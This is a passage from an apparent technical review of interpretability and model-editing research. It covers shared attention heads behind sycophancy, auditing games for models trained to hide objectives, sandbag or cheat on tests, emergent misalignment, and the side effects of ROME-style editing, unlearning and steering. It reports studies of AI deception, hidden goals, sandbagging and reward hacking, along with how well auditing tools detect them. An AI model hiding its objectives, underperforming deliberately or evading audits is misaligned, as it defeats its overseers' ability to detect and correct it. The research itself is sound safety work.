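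This assumes that each common part needs only one explanation. The 50 tasks use common parts 50 × 24 = 1,200 times, so each common part serves 20 tasks on average. If the auditor has to explain each common part again for every task that uses it, the count returns to 1,200 + 300 = 1,500. The reduction therefore depends on parts keeping the same role across tasks, but some attention heads help with one task and hinder another.

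Checking that a part still does its known job may be cheaper than explaining it from scratch. After the first use of each common part, 1,140 uses remain. If a check costs a fraction c of a full explanation, then

total cost = 360 + 1,140c

With c = 0.1, the total is 474, so quick checks would preserve most of the reduction in work as long as the parts pass them. Skipping the checks would be risky because a mistake about one common part would affect about 20 tasks. The example leaves out the connections between parts, which can differ even when the parts are the same.

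### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines whether a sycophantic model misses the user's mistake or notices it and agrees anyway. It covers twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

In the sycophancy task, the user suggests an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the factual lying task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, and does not have to lie itself. Pandey uses "lying" for an internal signal that distinguishes false statements from true ones. In a separate experiment, seven models were told to assert a falsehood.

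A head belongs to the shared circuit if it meets four criteria:

1. It ranks among the top heads for both tasks, using different questions for each. The ranking depends on how much a head's output differs between right and wrong statements, and the number of top heads is the square root of the number of heads in the model.
2. Its outputs in the two tasks point in similar directions.
3. Patching confirms that it has a causal effect.
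4. It matters for the model's behaviour. Pandey assesses this separately, because the evidence is different in the largest models.

Based only on the ranking, the two tasks share 40% to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%, while chance would give about one shared head per model. The tasks share 13 of 15 top heads in Gemma-2-2B (a Jaccard index of 0.76), 57 of 72 in Llama-3.1-70B (0.66), and 16 of 40 in Microsoft's Phi-4 (0.25). Some of these heads are probably important for many tasks. But when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with one that did not involve judging correctness, the overlap fell to 5 of 15.

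The causal tests are less consistent. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual judgements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The rise in sycophancy suggests that these heads signal when the user is wrong and help the model disagree. Pandey takes the results as evidence that the heads control deference, not knowledge. However, if the model used the same signal to judge statements, silencing the heads should have harmed those judgements too. Gemma must either have another way to judge statements or use the heads differently in the two tasks.

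In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points, whereas an auditor who had explained the shared heads in Gemma would have predicted an increase. The ranking of heads also doesn't always match their causal importance. When Pandey patched heads one at a time, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

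Pandey describes the shared heads in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models as sufficient but not uniquely necessary. Patching in their activations from prompts where the user was right restored about 13% of the difference that the user's mistake had made, while patching random heads restored almost nothing. The shared heads can therefore shift the answer slightly on their own. Replacing their outputs with averages did no more damage than replacing those of random heads.

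Pandey attributes this to redundant pathways in large models. Removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream did raise sycophancy by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. But this affects every part of the model that writes in that direction, so it is weak evidence about these particular heads. An auditor could explain the shared heads correctly and still miss other routes to the same behaviour.

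An explanation can also carry over from one model to another but leave out what an auditor needs to know. Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.3 started from the same base model, but Llama-3.3 had newer training in how to respond to users. It agreed with mistaken users 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1, yet the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51. An auditor could learn very little from a list of those heads about which model was more sycophantic.

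The same heads can also carry different signals for different tasks. On matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads rank highly, but they write in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation for sycophancy itself in Llama-3.3-70B, where probes trained on other kinds of truth were barely better than guessing at recognising sycophantic lies.

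The two studies define sycophancy differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Pandey compared users who were right with users who were wrong, while Ying and colleagues compared cases where the model changed its answer to please the user with cases where it did not.

### Different ways of pressing a model to agree

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing right and wrong opinions. Chen, Ying and colleagues instead compared prompts that stated a wrong opinion with prompts that stated none, using questions where the opinion changed the model's answer.

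In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, researchers found a small set of early heads that carry the opinion to the end of the prompt before later heads retrieve an answer. Ablating the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and had little effect on accuracy. Ablating heads that matter for sycophancy can therefore make a model either more or less sycophantic, depending on what those heads do.

An explanation of the early heads carries over well to other prompts that state an opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the questions had no multiple-choice options. Eight also stayed the same when the user gave the opinion only after the model's first answer, or described the wrong answer without using any of its words.

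But when the user only expressed doubt by asking "Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads stayed the same. Several of the newly important heads seem to suppress the model's original answer. An auditor who had studied only sycophancy toward stated opinions would miss much of the mechanism behind this other common form.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

The researchers in these studies knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but an auditor often has to discover the behaviour first. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it.

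In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the way its answers were scored during training and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the objective. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent that repeated the audit succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to success.

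Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools helped auditors by letting them trace odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. An outside auditor might not have that data, and some harmful behaviours may have no such obvious source.

Anthropic tested a new auditing tool, the natural language autoencoder, without giving auditors the training data. In this tool, one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The model under audit had a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors with the tool identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, while those without it succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

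This result gives some support to the argument from reuse, because one discovery explains dozens of behaviours. But the discovery is a shared motivation, and Anthropic did not test whether the behaviours depend on the same parts of the model. The success rate is also low, and the descriptions can be wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares true descriptions with fluent alternatives that contain false claims.

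The true description won only 56% to 64% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that extended training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks, so more training won't necessarily fix this.

Sparse autoencoders come closer to the common stock in the invented example. Researchers label the features once, using general text, and auditors then apply the labels to behaviour nobody has studied before. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this and other tools on 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it and half from conversations that demonstrate it, and all were then trained not to confess to it.

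An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Whether internal tools improved on this depended on how the model had learned its behaviour:

- For models trained on documents, with the weaker form of training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- For models trained on conversations, with the same training against confession, they made almost no difference.
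- For models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The most successful tool used another model to write many different texts for the target to continue, and did not examine the target's internals. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 58% of attempts.

Feature labels helped in some cases. Sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success at detecting one model's scepticism of AI regulation from 1 of 16 attempts to 8. The agent did not discover that another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. That model's active features included a relevant one, for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding instead.

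### From one model to another

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether success on one model predicts success on another. They used seven training methods to give harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, to models with about one billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed the same quirk about equally often.

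Even so, internal tools revealed the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to audit across quirks, tools and architectures. Quirks built into a model's original training were often harder to find than those added afterwards. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that measures of a test model's realism correlate with how easy it is to audit. Success in an auditing game is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on a model whose flaw arose on its own.

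Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

They then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would affect the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here for Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B.

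The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. An accurate label for an active feature can therefore leave the cause of a behaviour unexplained. The test was not a complete audit, because the agents could not patch or ablate anything and the behaviours were not deliberately hidden.

None of these exercises measured the saving in the invented example. Measuring it would require auditors to explain parts of a model in one set of behaviours, then investigate a new behaviour with and without those explanations. If reuse helps, auditors with the explanations should reach the right answer faster or more often.

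### What common parts leave out

Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole components have low specificity, which is a problem for auditors. Suppose the fifty-first task in the example is a harmful behaviour that uses 24 common parts and six of its own. The auditor already understands 80% of its parts, but harmless tasks use those parts too. What makes the behaviour harmful may depend on the other six, or on how the model connects all 30.

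Signals common to harmful and harmless behaviour can also cause false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of these models, but also reacted to harmless habits that the opposing team had added as distractions. The auditors used these probes and other methods, but classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase.

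An unusual behaviour may also rely on parts of the model that are inactive in ordinary conversation. One of the models in AuditBench gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. Several of them read activations from 50 general prompts, which probably did not trigger the behaviour. When the agent instead had the model write user messages, the model wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent found the behaviour this way in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the model.

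Understanding a model's common parts could still help an auditor by narrowing the search to the rare ones. But finding the rare parts requires prompts that trigger the behaviour they produce, and the auditor doesn't have those prompts when the behaviour is hidden.

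## What else changes when a shared part is edited?

When Li and Subramani ablated the components for one task, performance on other tasks also fell. However, engineers correcting a fault seldom remove whole components from a model they intend to use. They are more likely to rewrite a fact, make the model forget a topic, steer it or fine-tune it. All of these changes have side effects, but it is often unclear whether shared parts cause them.

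### How an edited fact spills over

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for rewriting a single fact in a model. For example, it can change where a model places the Space Needle tower from Seattle to Paris.

ROME treats part of an MLP block as a memory. The first half of the block turns the subject's name into a vector called a key (which has nothing to do with the keys in attention heads). A weight matrix W then turns the key into a value, a vector that adds information about the subject to the residual stream. To edit the fact, the researchers compute the key for "Space Needle", k\*, and search for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris". They then change W so that it returns v\* for k\* but disturbs its output for other keys as little as possible:

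new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the covariance of the keys, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by some other key k gives the change in the output for that key:

change at k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the intended change, and the fraction is the share of that change applied to k. The share is 1 when k equals k\* and 0 when the two keys do not overlap.

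Suppose C is the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and k = (0.6, 0.8). The fraction is then 0.6/1, so 60% of the change spills over. If k is the key for another Seattle landmark, that landmark gets 60% of the push towards Paris. Whether the model's answer about it changes also depends on how confident the model was and on what later layers do.

C reduces the edit's effect along directions that are common in ordinary text. Suppose the edited key is (0.6, 0.8), the other key is (1, 0), and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1 because keys are usually larger along the first axis. The share is then 0.15/0.73, or 21%, compared with 60% if C were the identity.

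Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, computed this share for pairs drawn from 128 facts in eleven models. Most values were close to zero, especially in larger models, but a few were very high. In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the share was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit there that makes French Mayakovsky's native language also makes it Bukovsky's. (ROME normally edits a later layer, where other pairs may overlap.)

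The spill-over from successive edits adds up. If 1,000 equally large edits each pass 1% of their change to the same unrelated fact, the total is ten times the size of one edit when the changes all point the same way. When they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the total is about a third the size of one edit. Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason models fail after many edits. They derived this from the formula and showed that keys do overlap, but did not vary the overlap to see whether the damage changed.

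### Damage to neighbouring facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) varied the overlap in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using ordinary fine-tuning instead of ROME. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data left out the unknown facts, so the damage came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

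The researchers then taught the model 10,000 invented facts, each placing a made-up location in a real country. Some locations had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". For two intermediate groups, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. Before training, they measured how similar the model's representations of these names were to those of real cities:

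| Made-up names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Learning a million invented facts lowered the model's score by 39 points when the facts used realistic names and by at most 4 when they used random identifiers, although the model learned both sets completely. The amount of new information therefore mattered much less than its overlap with what the model already knew. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the one for ROME. According to the formula, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's answer about Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys.

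This is good causal evidence because the researchers controlled the overlap and kept the training the same. But they controlled the overlap through the spelling of the names, so some other difference between realistic names and identifiers might contribute. The experiment also doesn't identify which parts of the model are responsible, though a separate test suggests the MLP blocks are. Training only those blocks produced nearly the same learning and forgetting as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

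For ROME and similar methods, the evidence is mostly correlational. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared the activations for pairs of facts in a single layer of three models. They then edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's prediction for the other changed. Across five editing methods, the rank correlation between the similarity of the activations and the size of the change was 0.70 to 0.92. They chose their 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation, so the relationship may be weaker for facts chosen at random.

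Spill-over can also be useful. If a company moves its headquarters to another country, an edit to its headquarters city should also change the country. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) points out that close coupling between facts helps an edit spread when the facts should change together, but causes conflict when they should not.

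How much damage an edit does depends heavily on the method. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its edits over several MLP blocks, while AlphaEdit confines them to directions that should not affect stored knowledge. *SUIT* (2025) compares the two after single edits to facts about well-known subjects. On a test of whether editing one relation leaves others unchanged, AlphaEdit scored 0.60 and MEMIT 0.22. But MEMIT also scored only 0.13 on a test of whether the edit applies when a prompt uses another name for the subject, so its 0.22 may be partly due to edits that worked badly in general.

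### Damage after many edits

Most of the serious damage to general abilities appears after many edits. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that adding medical facts one after another with ROME or MEMIT also harms a small Llama model's knowledge of non-medical subjects, while AlphaEdit leaves that knowledge relatively stable. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that even AlphaEdit substantially harmed performance on mathematics, sentiment analysis and logical inference when it changed thousands of facts at once.

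The usual tests of an edit can miss such damage because they check only whether the fact changed, whether the change holds when the question is reworded, and whether similar facts stayed the same. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) used several methods to make 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to a Mistral model of similar size. Three combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while measured edit success stayed at 100%.

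The most cautious method, a gentle form of LoRA (which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices), left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%. But the model became worse at choosing when to rely on a document that contradicted its memory, even for facts that had not been edited. In the quarter of these choices where its confidence was highest, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. In a test with one correct, one outdated and one misleading document for each question, accuracy fell from 59% to 47%.

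Random changes of the same size to the same layers had almost no effect on these decisions, so disturbing the weights by that amount is not enough to cause the problem. MEMIT's edits also did other damage, roughly tripling the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The edits changed five MLP blocks. Anand found that applying the change to any one block had almost no effect, while leaving out any one block undid about half the harm. This shows that the changes caused the harm in combination, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same neurons or directions to recall facts and judge documents.

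Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, give more direct evidence of a shared part. They split MLP weight matrices in Llama-3-8B into singular directions and ranked the directions by how strongly the matrix acts along each one. Keeping only the strongest directions, which account for 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on a set of language-understanding tasks. Random changes along strong directions also did far more damage than equally large changes along weak ones.

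The researchers then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, in rounds of 100. Performance was stable for about ten rounds but had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth. By then, some of the strongest directions had turned nearly 90 degrees. Removing the components of each edit that involved these directions helped several methods preserve both the edits and the model's general abilities. This makes it plausible that damage to shared directions causes the collapse, but removing those components also makes each edit smaller, which could reduce the damage by itself.

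*EngramEdit* (2026) similarly penalises large changes to frequently reused embeddings in a model with a separate memory for short phrases. The model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. But the method also limits edits to selected phrases, so this result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

### Locating a fact before editing it

Finding where a model stores a fact and editing it there seems a sensible way to limit side effects from shared parts. Meng and colleagues chose where ROME edits by using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name, restored activations from a run without noise at a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. On average, the most important MLP blocks were in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

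But tracing individual facts was a poor guide to editing them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each with ROME at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation of −0.13).

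ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. However, tracing was nearly as uninformative for other editing methods and for other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. It explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. Tracing also poorly predicted how well an edit left similar subjects unchanged.

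Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream, so the edited layer need not be where the fact is stored. The spill-over formula fits this explanation because it depends on how much the keys overlap at the edited layer, not on whether that layer originally supplied the answer. This may be why Baser and colleagues could predict side effects from the similarity of activations. For an engineer, it is probably more useful to know how similar two facts' keys are in the MLP block being edited than to know that both facts depend on the same block.

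### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text, from a model without retraining it from scratch. *RippleBench* (2025) defines the ripple effect of unlearning as the average change in the model's knowledge at each distance in meaning from the target. Ideally, the model would lose a lot of knowledge near the target and very little further away.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured this pattern with 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, drawn from ten topics. They used three unlearning algorithms on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested the target passages, other passages on the same topic and passages on other topics. They also gave the Llama model a multiple-choice quiz before and after gradient ascent, an algorithm that trains a model to predict the target text badly:

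| Knowledge tested | Increase in perplexity | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target passages | 5.0 times | 61.4% to 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.5 times | 57.9% to 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.3 times | 59.0% to 56.2% |

The model lost nearly a third as much accuracy on other topics as on the passages it was supposed to forget. The other two algorithms had much weaker effects, raising perplexity on the target passages by 5% to 65%. The average damage still declined with distance from the target in every combination of model and algorithm.

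Su and colleagues could predict much of this damage before any unlearning. For gradient ascent on the Llama model, their best predictor explained 82% of the variation on topics it had not seen. On a final reserved topic, the figure was 57% to 71%, depending on the type of predictor. The most useful inputs were the texts' similarity in meaning, vocabulary and length. This shows that unlearning some texts tends to damage the model's handling of similar ones, but similarity between texts is not evidence that they share parts of the model. Gradient ascent also does nothing to preserve other knowledge, so the losses on distant topics may reflect general damage. Random weight changes like Anand's would be a useful control.

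Some of the loss may not be a side effect of unlearning, because a model that had never seen the target text might also know less about related subjects. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) accounts for this in image classifiers by comparing the model after unlearning with one retrained without the target data, and counts only the losses that retraining would have avoided as collateral damage. Su and colleagues compared each model with its original version, so their figures include both kinds of loss.

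### Steering

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, but it also has side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these effects for 67 behaviours, such as giving concise answers, taking the initiative and disclosing uncertainty. In each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, they found directions that reliably changed 47 to 52 of these behaviours. They steered each behaviour at several strengths, and another model scored every response for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

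A third to a half of the tested pairs of behaviours had a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to take the initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected only nine.

One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse responses, explains about 64% of the variation. Some of this could follow from what the behaviours mean, since a response that explains more is bound to be less concise. But response length accounts for at most 19% of the side effects. Without steering, the strongest pattern explains no more than 10% of the variation, so the behaviours do not normally vary together nearly this much.

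Similarity between steering directions explains at most 23% of the side effects. One reason is that the effect between two behaviours often depends on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% have effects with opposite signs. Similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it cannot predict both effects. It is also a poor safety check, because steering along directions with little similarity to the one for refusal can still change how often a model refuses.

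Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a steering direction would change as it passed through later layers. They learned this from the model's unsteered activations and used probes to read the likely effect on each behaviour. When the method predicted a large side effect, it was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. This suggests that the side effects arise largely through the model's ordinary processing.

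Steering can affect any later component, including ones that the steered behaviour never needed, so a side effect on another behaviour does not show that the two normally depend on the same parts. To test whether shared parts cause the side effect, researchers could find components that matter for both behaviours, hold their outputs fixed during steering and see whether the side effect disappears.

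### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in apparently unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and each set made the model broadly misaligned. Asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also produced emergent misalignment.

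Researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and found that ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed it. The increase in this feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the comparison.

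Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of characters during its original training. On their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the representation of characters who would give such advice, and those characters also behave badly in other situations. The shared part would be this representation, which influences behaviour across many tasks.

This is stronger evidence of a shared cause than the studies of unlearning and steering provide, because the researchers identified a specific feature and changed the behaviour in both directions. Steering shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but not how much of the effect of fine-tuning depends on it. No single feature produced the same pattern of behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models. The toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend illegal actions but not give more factually wrong answers, while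 a feature for sarcasm and satire does cause factual errors.

Later work supports the idea that these representations exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies persona directions before creating any misaligned model. It then intervenes on those directions, using matched random directions as controls, so its evidence goes beyond describing a model that is already misaligned.

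*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the comparison to several other models, which gave misaligned responses 17% to 35% of the time after fine-tuning. In all of these models, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, and many concerned the structure of the prompt or conversation.

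Corrections can spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost completely removed the misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the misalignment to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the correction spread less fully to its coding than to its general behaviour.

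## Can an edit be confined to one task?

Engineers can reduce an edit's side effects on other behaviours by avoiding directions that other facts depend on, changing a smaller part of the model, or applying the edit only to certain prompts. Developers can also train the model so that some capabilities end up in separate parts. Each of these methods has a drawback.

### Avoiding the directions other facts use

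In the earlier example, a plain ROME edit to a fact with the key (1, 0) passed 60% of its change to a fact with the key (0.6, 0.8). To protect the second fact, the engineer can restrict the edit to the direction at right angles to its key. The share of the change that any key receives is then its product with (1, −0.75):

edited key: 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 1

protected key: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0

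The edit takes full effect and leaves the protected fact unchanged, but the vector (1, −0.75) has a length of 1.25, so the update is 1.25 times as large as the plain one. In general, this factor is 1/√(1 − s²), where s is the cosine similarity between the two keys. It is 2.3 when s is 0.9 and 7.1 when s is 0.99, and it grows without limit as s approaches 1.

The larger update can also disturb unprotected facts. A third key at (0, 1) would receive none of the plain edit but −75% of the restricted one. If the engineer protects that key as well, the two protected keys span the whole plane, so any edit would change the output for at least one of them.

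A real MLP block has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to estimate which directions a model's existing knowledge depends on. It treats a direction as free if the keys of these facts barely use it, and restricts every edit to the free directions. It also penalises large updates and changes to facts edited earlier.

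After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% after editing with MEMIT. For neighbouring facts that had not been edited, it still favoured the right answer in 67.9% of cases, compared with 51.6% with MEMIT and 89.5% before editing. Scores on six general language tests stayed close to their original level even after 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit was a large improvement on MEMIT, but it still did considerable damage to neighbouring facts.

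Most of the improvement probably doesn't come from avoiding the protected directions. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaEdit's default settings exclude only a few dozen directions. Removing this restriction hardly changed the results, while weakening the penalty on large updates made the edits fail. Excluding more directions made neighbouring facts safer, but far fewer edits succeeded. As in the two-dimensional example, the edits needed some of the same directions as the protected facts.

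In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out that existing knowledge typically uses every direction at least slightly, so no direction is completely free. Each edit therefore disturbs the protected facts a little. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's total disturbance often exceeded MEMIT's. BetaEdit penalises this disturbance directly, and every 1,000 edits it recalculates which directions to treat as free, to account for earlier edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) also updates these directions as edits accumulate.

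When Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B one fact at a time, AlphaEdit's success rate on one benchmark had fallen to zero by 5,000 edits. BetaEdit still succeeded on 73% of facts after 10,000 edits, but the share of unrelated facts the model got right had fallen from 22% to 10%. (These figures are low partly because the right answer had to be the model's top prediction.)

This approach also depends on each fact having a fairly distinct key. Standard methods edit at the subject's name. When Liu and colleagues instead edited at the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", 2,000 edits ruined all three models they tested, even though the method was designed to protect earlier edits.

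Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, confirmed the original results for 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edited facts for which the model preferred the new answer, and the percentage of neighbouring facts for which it preferred the right one:

| Edits | Llama-3-8B, edited | Llama-3-8B, neighbouring | GPT-J, edited | GPT-J, neighbouring |
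|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

Both measures compare two answers, so guessing would give about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Other tests of Llama-3-8B show clearer damage. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Editing ordinary facts can also weaken a safety behaviour. After about 5,000 edits, the model became much worse at XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

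The method also works better on some architectures than others, succeeding on 99.8% of facts in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45% in Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, which AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for.

### Changing smaller parts

Editing a few neurons should affect fewer other tasks than editing a whole MLP block. But few of the neurons that matter in one example also matter across the task, so editing only those few might correct the behaviour on some prompts but not others.

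Selecting neurons more strictly doesn't solve this. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to matter in 85% of a task's examples instead of half, almost no neurons qualified, and the loss of accuracy attributable to the circuit fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19. The engineer could instead choose different neurons for each prompt, but would then need many edits rather than one.

Yang and colleagues' own method works with individual weights, which are smaller still. FisherEdit can change any weight in the matrices it edits, but it makes changes to important weights more costly:

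penalty = λ × sum over all weights of (importance × change²)

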